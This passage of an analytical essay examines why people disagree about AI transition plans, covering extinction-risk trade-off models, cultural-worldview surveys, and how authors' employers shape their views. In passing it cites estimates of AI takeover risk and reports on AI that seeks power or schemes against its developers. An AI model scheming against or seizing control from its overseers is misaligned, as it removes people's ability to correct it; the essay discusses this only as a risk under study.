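$$\gamma=1:\quad e^{-0.2}\,(6+2)=6.55$$

$$\gamma=2:\quad e^{-0.2}\,(7-e^{-2})=5.62$$

The first person should use the AI and the second should refuse, even though they agree about every fact and forecast. For the second person, no amount of wealth can raise the value of life above 7, so even unlimited consumption would justify at most a one in seven chance of extinction.

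Jones calls the two levels of risk he uses "completely made up", and says the models are for understanding the trade-off, not settling it. In an article by SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, he says it is surprising that people with *γ* at 1 would accept a one in three chance of killing everyone. Economists can try to estimate *γ* from the risks people take with their own money, but using it to decide for all of humanity is a value judgement. The answer also depends on whose life the formula describes, since Jones points out that poorer people gain more from extra consumption and so would be more willing to gamble.

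He finds one important exception to the caution that comes with a high *γ*. If AI also helps people live longer, even people who care little about extra wealth may accept large risks. Bostrom's model is about exactly this possibility. In its simplest version, people have 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, then launching raises life expectancy when

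$$(1-x)\times1400>40$$

which is true for any risk below about 97%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

This result treats a year of life a thousand years from now as worth the same as next year. Suppose instead that each year counts for 3% less than the one before. With the death rates Bostrom assumes, the life ahead is worth about 18 years without superintelligence and 33 with it, and the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%. The table shows when to launch if the risk starts at 50%, using figures from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Safety progress is the proportion of the remaining risk that research removes each year.

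| Safety progress per year | All years count equally | Each year counts 3% less |
|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Never launch |
| 0.1% | Launch at once | Wait 142 years |
| 1% | Launch at once | Wait 29 years |
| 10% | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 11.3 years |
| 50% | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 3.9 years |

A difference in values alone reverses the answer in the first row but doesn't change it in the last. Whether people need to argue about the discount rate therefore depends on how fast they believe safety research will progress.

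Counting future generations would change the answer much more. In Bostrom's model, about 22% of the people alive today would die during a ten-year delay. If the delay lowered the risk of extinction by only one percentage point, it would do them far more harm than good. But suppose that a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. Lowering the risk by one point would then save ten billion lives on average, more than the number of people alive today. Bostrom's earlier work showed that even very long delays can be best when future generations count, and he leaves the question out of the new paper.

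The paper's conclusion has upset people who might be expected to benefit from it. Bostrom thinks older people should generally want superintelligence sooner, because they have less time to wait for it. Olle Häggström, a 58-year-old mathematician, calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He also worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65, so his objection isn't only about future generations.

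In the two models, values can reverse a plan, but that doesn't establish that values explain the plans people have actually written, because nobody has measured Amodei's *γ* or the discount rates of MIRI's researchers.

### Can a value be a crux?

Values can be cruxes too, since someone in Jones's model whose *γ* rose from 1 to 2 would turn down the 20 years of AI. Whether a value is a crux depends on the person's beliefs. Jones's results can be arranged as a small map with a belief in the rows and a value in the columns:

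| | Extra wealth loses value slowly (*γ* = 1) | Extra wealth loses value quickly (*γ* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| **1% risk per year** | Use AI for 40 years | Use AI for 4.5 years |
| **2% risk per year** | Don't use AI | Don't use AI |

Suppose one person is in the top left cell and another in the bottom right. They disagree about both the risk and the value of wealth. If the first person learns that the risk is 2%, the two will agree on what to do despite their different values. If the second person learns that the risk is 1%, they will still disagree about whether to use the AI for 40 years or less than five. Someone using a map that listed only beliefs would expect agreement in both cases.

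Values are harder to use in the double crux method than empirical beliefs. Two people who disagree about how gradually capabilities will arrive can at least wait and see, but no future event will show what *γ* ought to be. That also makes it hard to calculate the value of information for a question about values, because the formula requires a probability for each answer. People do change their values after hearing an argument or thinking about an unfamiliar case, but two people who consider the same case may move in opposite directions.

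An apparent value can also turn out to be a belief. Wang might oppose a handover because he thinks people should govern themselves, or because he expects AI to govern badly. In Koçak and colleagues' terms, his objection is a derivative if it would disappear once he was sure that AI would govern well, and a root if it would not.

A map with both beliefs and values would need answers to questions that separate them. Since choices alone can't do this, the mapmaker has to ask each author to imagine that the factual question is settled:

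| Value | Belief that is easy to confuse with it | Question that settles the belief in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | How likely a catastrophe is | If the risk were exactly 5%, would you go ahead? |
| Weight of future generations | How fast safety research will progress | Would you wait 20 years to lower the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%? |
| Liberty | Whether restrictions would work | Would you ban some AI research if the ban were sure to work? |
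| Concentration of power | Whether spreading AI makes it more dangerous | If both were equally safe, should one democracy control superintelligence, or many countries? |
| Who may decide | Whether the public would choose well | Would you accept a pace you thought was wrong if a citizens' assembly chose it? |
| AI in government | Whether AI would govern well | If AI governed better than people and they could remove it, would you still object? |

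The answers would be rough, because few people have decided exactly how much risk they would accept for a given benefit. Some will refuse to imagine that the factual question is settled, especially if they think their opponents are wrong to treat it as settled.

Koçak and colleagues suggest that disagreements over values call for negotiation or reframing, since more evidence is unlikely to resolve them. Negotiation can work without changing anyone's values if it finds an option that serves both sides. Bostrom, for example, considers what would happen if less advanced AI or other research produced treatments that greatly slowed ageing. In one version of his model, with an initial risk of 50%, a large enough fall in death rates would lengthen the best pause before launch from 1.3 years to 6.3. A halt that exempted medical AI might therefore win over some people who oppose a halt for the sake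 of people dying now.

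## Do temperament and worldview shape the plans people prefer?

Some people doubt that evidence or negotiation will settle much, because they think the disagreement begins with intuition. When Plan A came out in July 2026, the journalist Timothy B. Lee found it so implausible that he wasn't sure where to start. thezvi quotes him describing an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like him who don't. Lee says the first group holds this belief at "such a deeply intuitive level" that it is hard to discuss, and that neither side can quite believe the other is serious. thezvi hopes to persuade Lee, given enough time, but hasn't yet found an argument that works on people who share Lee's intuition.

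Social scientists have two main theories of where intuitions about danger come from. One emphasises the feelings a hazard arouses, and the other emphasises people's ideas about how society should be ordered.

### Dread and social order

Paul Slovic and his colleagues developed the psychometric approach in the 1970s and 1980s. According to *Perception of Occupational and Environmental Risks and Hazards among Mineworkers*, they wanted to know why laypeople judge the risks of technologies differently from experts. Participants rate how risky they find each hazard on a list, then rate it on nine characteristics, such as whether people accept the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, and how new it is. Researchers then check which characteristics tend to go together. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* explains that three groups keep turning up: dread,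 unfamiliarity and the number of people exposed. People tend to see a hazard as riskier when they dread it or it is unfamiliar.

Extinction caused by AI would score high on all three. But people don't always worry most about the most dreadful outcome. The University of Zurich describes three online experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi with over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants worried more about immediate harms, such as job losses and discrimination, than about AI threatening humanity. People can also dread something they consider fairly unlikely, and *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* gives nuclear war as an example.

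The psychometric approach is good at explaining why people fear some hazards more than others, but less good at explaining why two people disagree about the same hazard. To explain a disagreement over AI, researchers using this approach would have to show that one person finds AI more dreadful or less familiar than the other does.

The other theory is about differences between people. In 1982, the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky proposed that people believe in the dangers that fit their view of how society should work. Dan Kahan later turned the idea into survey questions and called his version cultural cognition. One of his scales measures individualism, the view that people should look after themselves without help or interference from society. Another measures egalitarianism, which favours more equality between groups that differ in race, gender,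 wealth or power. On this theory, an individualist tends to doubt a danger if the obvious remedy is government control.

Worldview may shape which plans people prefer partly through trust. *The associations of cultural worldviews, political orientation* (2023) found that people with individualist and hierarchical worldviews were less trusting and, as a result, less worried about COVID-19. Two people with different worldviews could therefore read the same warning about AI and disagree about whether to believe its source.

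An informal version of this theory is the suspicion that some people reject superintelligence so that they can keep worrying about governments. This suspicion is hard to test by reading what critics write. Someone who dislikes controls on computing power and also doubts the danger may doubt it because they dislike the controls, or may equally dislike the controls because they see no danger that would justify them.

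### What surveys on AI have found

The most detailed test of cultural cognition on AI predates ChatGPT. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 American adults in 2021. They measured individualism, egalitarianism, general aversion to risk, and scepticism about technology, and called all four "cultural values". They compared a statistical model that included the effects of these values on attitudes to AI with one that left them out. Both models included demographics and political orientation.

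| Attitude | Variation explained with the four values | Variation explained without them |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me | 27.4% | 13.4% |
| AI will benefit society | 26.2% | 11.0% |
| People should use AI | 47.0% | 46.1% |
| Someone should manage AI carefully | 23.5% | 9.0% |
| The government should regulate AI | 20.1% | 8.4% |

The last row is the closest to a transition plan, and values add about 12 percentage points there. They add almost nothing to the prediction of support for using AI, probably because beliefs about AI's benefits already predict that support well. Those beliefs predicted support for regulation much less well. Among the public, values may therefore influence views on regulation without first changing beliefs about AI's benefits.

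The 12 points probably overstate the influence of worldview. To measure scepticism about technology, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues asked people whether "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable". Agreeing with that is close to stating a belief about AI.

Some effects also ran in an unexpected direction, which is a problem for the theory. Egalitarians usually support new technologies less than other people do, but in this survey they supported AI more, including AI-controlled weapons. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that people may expect automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies, which is plausible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result. Anyone using the theory to predict how egalitarians will react to superintelligence would have to guess whether they will support it more or less than other people.

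The survey also included 425 "experts", who were students finishing a master's-level course in AI. Only about 12% worked directly in the field. The students were about half a standard deviation less individualistic and less sceptical of technology than the public. On a five-point scale, they rated AI's benefit to society 0.82 points higher, yet the two groups' support for government regulation differed by 0.02 points. There were too few students for the full model, but a simpler exploratory analysis found that values mostly affected their support for using AI in the same direction as they did for the public.

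More recent studies are also about the public. *Trust, experience, and innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) found that American adults' concern about AI varied with whether they favoured precaution or unrestricted innovation. That distinction matters to transition plans, but it is almost a policy preference itself, so it can't do much to explain why people prefer one plan to another. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) draws on both theories to group American adults by how they see AI's risks and benefits, and relates the groups to concerns about driving safety. *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?* applies Slovic's approach to self-driving cars. None of these studies had participants choose between a halt, a slowdown and a race.

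### Two starting points

The forecasting study of concerned and sceptical camps included specialists, mostly in the concerned camp. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that many of the arguments were not really about AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned camp started from what happens when a more intelligent species arrives, as when humans wiped out large mammals on most continents. Both camps agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned camp thought it was that humans would keep surviving alongside something smarter.

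Outside the study, Williams (2026) defends the sceptics' starting point in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. He argues that rational people should begin by doubting any prediction of the largest and fastest transformation in history, because "crazy things rarely happen". But he thinks the best sceptical arguments cast doubt on the speed and scale of the change, not its direction. He also points out that a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about AI up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well. That is weak evidence against the assumption of slow change, at least for AI's capabilities, but one successful scenario doesn't show that Kokotajlo's reasoning is generally reliable.

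The camps also differed in how much they trusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Blake, one of the sceptics, said that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory", unless the theory is well grounded in something like mathematics. Some concerned participants replied that past rates of change are a poor guide if AI transforms the world. Rosenberg and colleagues write that the concerned camp still knew how often people have wrongly predicted upheaval from new technology, and that the sceptics knew major changes sometimes happen quickly.

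Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary questioned whether this was a difference in worldview. One pointed out that the concerned camp might trust such arguments only when they are about AI, which could be special pleading. Another thought one side had to rely on theory because nobody has ever built AGI or a technology that could kill everyone. Sceptics can point to the historical record, while anyone who expects extinction has to explain why the future will be different. A third reader accepted this explanation but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that forecasters get no extra credit for defending a difficult position well.

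If the second reader is right, the concerned camp's reliance on theory results from its view about AI rather than causing it. The study can't settle this, because its participants discussed only AI.

### Conscientiousness and openness

Rosenberg and colleagues also make some tentative remarks about personality, although nobody gave the participants a personality test. The sceptics spent more time on each question, were more likely to meet deadlines, and communicated a lot by email, which suggests they may have been more conscientious. Some early reviewers of the study guessed the concerned camp might be more open to new experience.

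Most of the sceptics had become superforecasters by making careful forecasts on many questions, which is a simpler explanation for their diligence. A study that recruited superforecasters for the concerned camp might have found the same diligence there. The remark about openness is only a hypothesis, and testing it would require separating interest in strange ideas from belief in this particular one.

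### Cruxes about method

Aryeh Englander, who helped lead MTAIR, has tried to turn such differences into cruxes. *Some “meta-cruxes” for AI x-risk debates* lists four, based on his impressions from several years of reading rather than a formal method.

The first crux is whether a chain of reasoning is enough to justify serious concern, or whether people should wait for empirical evidence or a proof. Englander associates accepting reasoning alone with philosophers and rationalists, and waiting for evidence or proof with engineers and practising scientists, with many exceptions. The second crux divides people who are willing to consider abstract arguments. Some give more weight to how AI works and to recent trends in the field, and others to broad economic models or to the outcomes of large groups of similar cases.

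The third is epistemic modesty, or how far people should defer to others who know as much as they do or more. If everyone agreed to be more modest, their forecasts would move closer together. For example, if a concerned forecaster at 20% and a sceptic at 0.12% gave each other's views the same weight as their own, both would end up at about 1.7%, using the geometric mean of their odds. If everyone agreed to rely on their own judgement instead, Englander expects their views would spread further apart.

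The last is risk tolerance. Englander suspects that many people who want others to take AI risk seriously are risk-averse, and that many who want to move ahead at full speed are risk-seeking. But in the survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, more risk-averse people supported AI more. The survey was mostly about uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, so Englander could still be right about superintelligence. Even so, a cautious person won't necessarily favour a halt, because someone who accepts Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery may see delay as the bigger risk.

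### Stating a worldview as a crux

Trust in theory can be written as a number. In an invented example, *t* is the chance that a long argument for catastrophe is sound. The risk is 40% if the argument is sound and 0.1% if it isn't:

$$\text{risk}=0.40\,t+0.001\,(1-t)$$

Someone who thinks the argument has an even chance of being sound puts the risk at about 20%. If a halt has drawbacks as bad as a 10% risk of catastrophe, this person should support a halt, but should stop supporting it if *t* falls below about 25%. Trust in theory is therefore a crux for them. They can also use evidence to set *t*, such as how often similar arguments about other technologies have turned out to be right.

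The example also suggests that distrust of theory can't fully explain the gap between the two camps. A sceptic who sets *t* at only 5% still arrives at a risk of 2.1%. Reaching the sceptics' median of 0.12% would require *t* to be about one in 2,000. The sceptic could also reach that median by keeping *t* at 5% and thinking that a sound argument would imply a risk of only 0.5%, but that would be an ordinary disagreement about what the argument shows.

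The concerned camp's comparison with other species is open to evidence too. One concerned participant lowered their estimate during the study after learning more about how often other species went extinct once humans arrived. Lee's intuition may be hard to explain, but it also concerns a question that people can argue about and evidence could settle: how much a very intelligent system could do. Mowshowitz's list of cruxes includes a similar question.

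Dread is harder to map because it isn't a claim. A person might predict, "If I were less afraid, I would stop supporting a halt", but that doesn't tell an opponent which fact to investigate. Dread might raise someone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, which they can check against the evidence. It might also make them consider a catastrophe worse, which is a matter of values. Some characteristics of a risk that go with dread are also reasonable grounds for objecting to it. Someone who objects that AI companies are exposing people to danger without their consent has given a reason, even if they are also frightened.

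Explaining why people hold a view doesn't show that it is false. An anxious person may be the first to notice a real danger, and an individualist may be right that a proposed treaty would give governments too much power. But if someone's temperament would have made them fear AI whether or not it was dangerous, their fear isn't evidence of danger, although their arguments still need an answer.

### What nobody has measured in experts

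No study seems to have measured dread, cultural worldview and personality in the people who write transition plans, or in AI researchers, and compared the results with the plans they prefer. The forecasting study would have been too small to fill this gap even if its participants had taken a personality test. With 11 people in each camp, it could reliably have detected only differences of about 1.25 standard deviations or more. Detecting a smaller difference of 0.4 standard deviations would take about 100 people in each camp.

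Researchers would also have to measure trust in theory on subjects other than AI, as Rosenberg and colleagues suggest. Researchers could show both camps many-step arguments about other technologies, without saying how the predictions turned out, and ask how likely each argument was to be right. If the concerned camp trusted these arguments no more than the sceptics did, a general trust in theory could not explain why the concerned camp fears AI.

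## Do plans follow from where their authors work?

An author's job is much easier to look up than their temperament. Students of bureaucracy have long said that "where you stand depends on where you sit", which they call Miles's law after the American budget official Rufus Miles. When one of his examiners took a job at a government agency he had criticised, Miles correctly predicted that he would soon be defending it.

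For transition plans, the law predicts that people at AI companies will give the central role to careful companies, people in national security will give it to the state, and campaigners will rely on public pressure.

### Who the plans rely on

Amodei's plan partly fits the prediction. In the Race to the Top, companies copy one another, and he thinks a leading company can do more to get the others to improve. But he proposed three steps in September 2026, and Anthropic could take only one of them alone, which was to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The others were limits on the pace of AI across democratic countries, which would need government support, and coordination with authoritarian states. By November, he was asking for legislation.

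Some of what Amodei asks for could cost Anthropic money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that regulation shouldn't weaken companies' liability for harm. But a draft law may be a better guide to a company's wishes than an essay. A draft law of Anthropic's leaked that autumn, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Amodei's essay came later, so the company may have changed its position by then.

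The prediction is less accurate for people outside the companies. MIRI's researchers try to win over the public, but their plan is a treaty between governments. Greenblatt works at a nonprofit and thinks most effort should go where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 for a government-run project, but he had worked at OpenAI, not for a security agency. Academics often look to governments too. Nichols (2026) reports one such appeal in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*.

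Almost all these authors now want governments to do a great deal. Where they work seems to have more effect on what they would let companies keep doing in the meantime. But this comparison covers only a few well-known texts. A fairer test would compare what companies, universities and campaign groups submit to the same government consultation, where everyone answers the same questions.

### Four mechanisms

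At least four mechanisms could make people's plans match their jobs, so even a perfect match wouldn't show why it exists. What we should expect when someone changes jobs depends on the mechanism.

| Mechanism | What should happen when someone changes jobs |
|---|---|
| Incentives shape beliefs | Their beliefs move towards the new employer's interests after they arrive |
| People join employers they already agree with | Their beliefs change first, and the new job follows |
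| Employers restrict what staff may say | Their public statements change, but their beliefs don't |
| Authors plan only for the levers within reach | They recommend different work, with the same forecasts and values |

Planning for the levers within reach is not a bias. Suppose an engineer at an AI company and a campaigner agree that an international deal to slow AI has a 10% chance of happening, and both accept Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of an AI takeover, 7% with a deal (Plan A) and 45% without one (Plan D). Cutting the risk without a deal by one point then lowers the overall risk by 0.9 points, and making a deal one point more likely lowers it by 0.38. The two people differ only in what they could achieve in a year:

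| | Engineer | Campaigner |
|---|---|---|
| Technical work: cut in the risk without a deal | 0.02 points | 0.001 points |
| Technical work: cut in the overall risk | **0.018 points** | 0.001 points |
| Campaigning: rise in the chance of a deal | 0.01 points | 0.05 points |
| Campaigning: cut in the overall risk | 0.004 points | **0.019 points** |

The engineer should do technical work and the campaigner should campaign. A map of their beliefs about AI would show no crux between them, because they differ only in the actions they can take.

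This mechanism can explain what authors choose to work on, but not what they think would be good for the world. Amodei calls a pause undesirable as well as infeasible. Someone with his beliefs and values should consider a pause undesirable whatever their job, so his disagreement with MIRI must have another source.

### Leaving Anthropic

Jacob Coxon seems mostly to have chosen employers he agreed with. According to *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026), he joined Anthropic mainly because of its reputation for safety. He resigned in September 2026, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. Leaving cost him money, because his equity was due to vest two months later.

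The reaction of Coxon's colleagues suggests that Anthropic's staff can speak fairly freely about danger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads another team at the company, publicly confirmed some of what Coxon said. Marks, writing in a personal capacity, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". But the company's leaders warn about the danger too, and staff may find it harder to criticise the company's strategy.

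Even outside the AI companies, some people seem cautious about criticising them. Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, has heard people worry about antagonising Anthropic, and thinks junior safety researchers, some of whom hope to work at the leading companies, hold back from criticising them. Joe Carlsmith moved to Anthropic from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he writes that he speaks only for himself, but that he shared the post with both organisations' communications staff before publishing it. Readers can't tell whether this changed anything, but they can compare his future writing with his earlier reports on AI that seeks power or schemes against its developers to check whether his views drift in the new job.

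Joe Benton moved in the other direction, from Anthropic's safety team to METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he calls for companies to disclose more about their progress, report incidents and near-misses, and submit to independent assessment. These proposals suit an evaluator such as METR, but he published them before starting work there, so METR's incentives had little time to affect him.

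Benton also thinks that just holding AI progress at today's pace could be a win, but he doubts that the political will for this will appear while outsiders can't see what the companies are doing. The measure he has picked might help with this wider aim. The post doesn't include what he recommended while he was at Anthropic, so we can't make a proper before-and-after comparison from it.

The best evidence that incentives shape beliefs comes from Zarkesh (2026), a former team leader at Anthropic. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, he says he left partly because he was no longer confident that the company made the world better off. He appreciated the extent of his own "motivated reasoning" only after leaving, so his beliefs changed both before and after the move.

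Zarkesh thinks the pressure affects beliefs about rivals. Anthropic justifies building the most advanced AI largely by its distrust of the other companies, so thinking better of them would make its own speed harder to defend. Staff who see themselves as altruists find it painful to consider that their work might be harmful. This would explain how employees can give alarming estimates of the risk and still favour a plan in which their company stays ahead.

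However, his change of mind has more than one possible cause. After leaving, he had hundreds of conversations with employees of other AI companies, safety researchers and journalists, which may have given him better information or a new set of people to agree with. His recommendation is also less of a break than his diagnosis, because it still gives the companies the central role. He wants them to trust one another enough to agree on a way of slowing down.

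### A promise withdrawn

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to stop on its own under certain conditions. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) describes it as a pledge to stop developing its models if it failed to control their risks. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. The company now offers only Amodei's assurance that it would stop if it lost faith in safe AI, which sets no conditions that outsiders can check.

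Anthropic's stated reason could be sincere and correct, but it is also the one a company under commercial pressure would find most convenient. Zarkesh places the decision in a longer series. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Each change suited Anthropic's business interests. If evidence alone had driven the changes, some should have gone against those interests.

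Zarkesh gives Anthropic credit for recently delaying its next big training run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work. Incentives evidently don't determine the company's decisions, though they may lead it to require more evidence before making an expensive one.

Amodei's change of mind about slowing down is just as ambiguous. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because studying the alignment of such weak models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks extra time is worth having now because researchers can learn much more from current models. But Anthropic was behind OpenAI in 2023, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that it is now winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has more to gain from an industry-wide slowdown than one trying to catch up.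 Both explanations predict the same change at about the same time. If Anthropic lost its lead and Amodei still wanted a slowdown, that would favour his explanation.

### Should safety-minded staff leave?

In October 2026, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio asked safety-minded staff at AI companies to quit. In Bengio (2026), he admits that he once fell into motivated reasoning too, telling himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a fix. He accepts that staff have real reasons to stay, since they have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he argues that their safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

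Those who stay reply that if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, according to Benton, who draws on conversations with people he knows. Hubinger, who is staying, says Anthropic is trying its best.

People outside the companies also make the case for staying. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, objects to the idea that careful companies must stop unilaterally and their staff must quit. He thinks a global pause offers the best chance of survival. If that fails, he wants the careful companies to use whatever lead they have for alignment research, with help from almost superintelligent AI. This requires good alignment teams inside those companies. He thinks some people would give up this fallback for little or no increase in the chance of a pause.

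In the invented example, the engineer who leaves to campaign gives up a gain of 0.018 points for one of 0.004. Leaving becomes slightly better if a public resignation makes a deal 0.05 points more likely, or if the engineer's replacement would do the same work almost as well. According to Antonin, Coxon's resignation got more than 115 million views, and the hundredth resignation like it would surely get fewer. Coxon could therefore have been right to leave and Hubinger right to stay, even if they agreed about everything.

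### Tegmark's two camps

In October 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the campaign group Future of Life Institute, described the AI safety community as split into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely", because it considers superintelligence inevitable and would rather its own company or country built it first. Camp B doesn't want anyone to race. Tegmark thinks Camp A tends to support self-regulation by companies, while Camp B tends to support binding safety standards like those for medicines.

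He used a public statement against superintelligence to tell the two camps apart. He invited the heads of the leading American AI companies to sign it, and none did. But he warned that a company salary doesn't reliably predict someone's camp. An employee of one company had told him he would sign if he didn't fear the professional consequences. This is direct evidence that employers can affect what staff say in public. In the discussion that followed, someone who appears to work at OpenAI disagreed with the statement but didn't expect colleagues to suffer for signing it.

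The main objection is that the camps combine a view about what the world should do with a choice about what to work on. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* argues that stopping the race and making a race go well are compatible, and that many people choose between them by asking which is feasible. One commenter on Tegmark's post fits neither camp because they wanted to try for global coordination while also preparing for rushed development, and didn't think a responsible company should stop alone. Amodei is also harder to place now that he wants binding legislation.

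*Plan 1 and Plan 2* adds that people who sincerely want to make a race go well often share communities with people who want to win it for status, and may absorb the second group's reluctance to support a halt. Its author worries that asking everyone to choose a side will push these two groups closer together.

### The critics' own interests

Critics of the companies have interests too. Bengio's appeal is also a recruitment notice for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safe AI. He writes that it lacks time and "people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. Fortune (2025) reported that the donors of its first $30 million included Tegmark's institute and Open Philanthropy. If safety-minded researchers leave the companies, LawZero will find hiring easier. A campaign group would struggle to raise money if its staff decided that the danger had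 passed.

Funders may affect which plans nonprofits write. Douglas argues that money and status draw people towards working with AI companies instead of pressuring them from outside. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), once made a very large grant that secured a seat on OpenAI's board, but by his account it has never directly funded campaigns for a pause. Douglas also describes Constellation, an office building that houses company staff alongside nonprofits such as Redwood Research and the AI Futures Project. He understands that Constellation withdrew MIRI's access for being too confrontational. The AI Futures Project still recommends an international slowdown, despite sharing the building with company staff.

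Opponents of AI regulation also accuse people who warn about AI of serving hidden interests. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, replies that industry insiders and political groups are promoting many of these attacks, though he accepts that the groups issuing warnings are also well funded. Each side can point to the other's funding, but that doesn't help a reader decide whether AI is dangerous.

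### What a motive can show

An author's motive doesn't refute an argument that readers can check. For example, Anthropic's revenue has no bearing on whether the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Amodei's position is that good choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz writes that Amodei "has to take this position" because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. That is a reason to examine the position closely, but the position could still be true. Mowshowitz also argues on substance that a company can influence its rivals from second place and so doesn't need to lead.

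In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) asks whether being paid billions of dollars changes the morality of building a dangerous technology more safely than one's competitors. He isn't sure, but he argues more firmly that anyone who takes on this responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. That argument would apply equally to an unpaid volunteer.

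Motives matter more when readers have to take someone's word. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain company can keep the risks very small. If its chief executive would say it can 95% of the time when that was true and 80% of the time when it was false, hearing the claim should raise the reader's confidence only to 54%. Suppose the head of the company's alignment team then says it can't. If this person would say so 60% of the time when the company couldn't and 10% of the time when it could, the reader's confidence should fall from 54% to about 17%.

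The second statement counts for more because it goes against the speaker's interests. Some cynics deny that it does, since warnings about AI's power might help to sell it. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts without company ties are just as worried. Amodei, for instance, was working on AI risk by 2016, long before he co-founded Anthropic, so he probably didn't adopt his fears to suit the company. The timing is much weaker evidence about his confidence that a company like his can reduce the danger, because the company was built on that belief.

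Testimony from people who resign needs a different correction. If a company has 3,000 employees, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of leaving with a public warning even when the company behaves well, there is a 95% chance that at least one will do so. A single resignation is then weak evidence that the company is behaving badly, however much the person gave up. Several independent resignations would be stronger evidence, as would a warning about specific decisions that outsiders could check.
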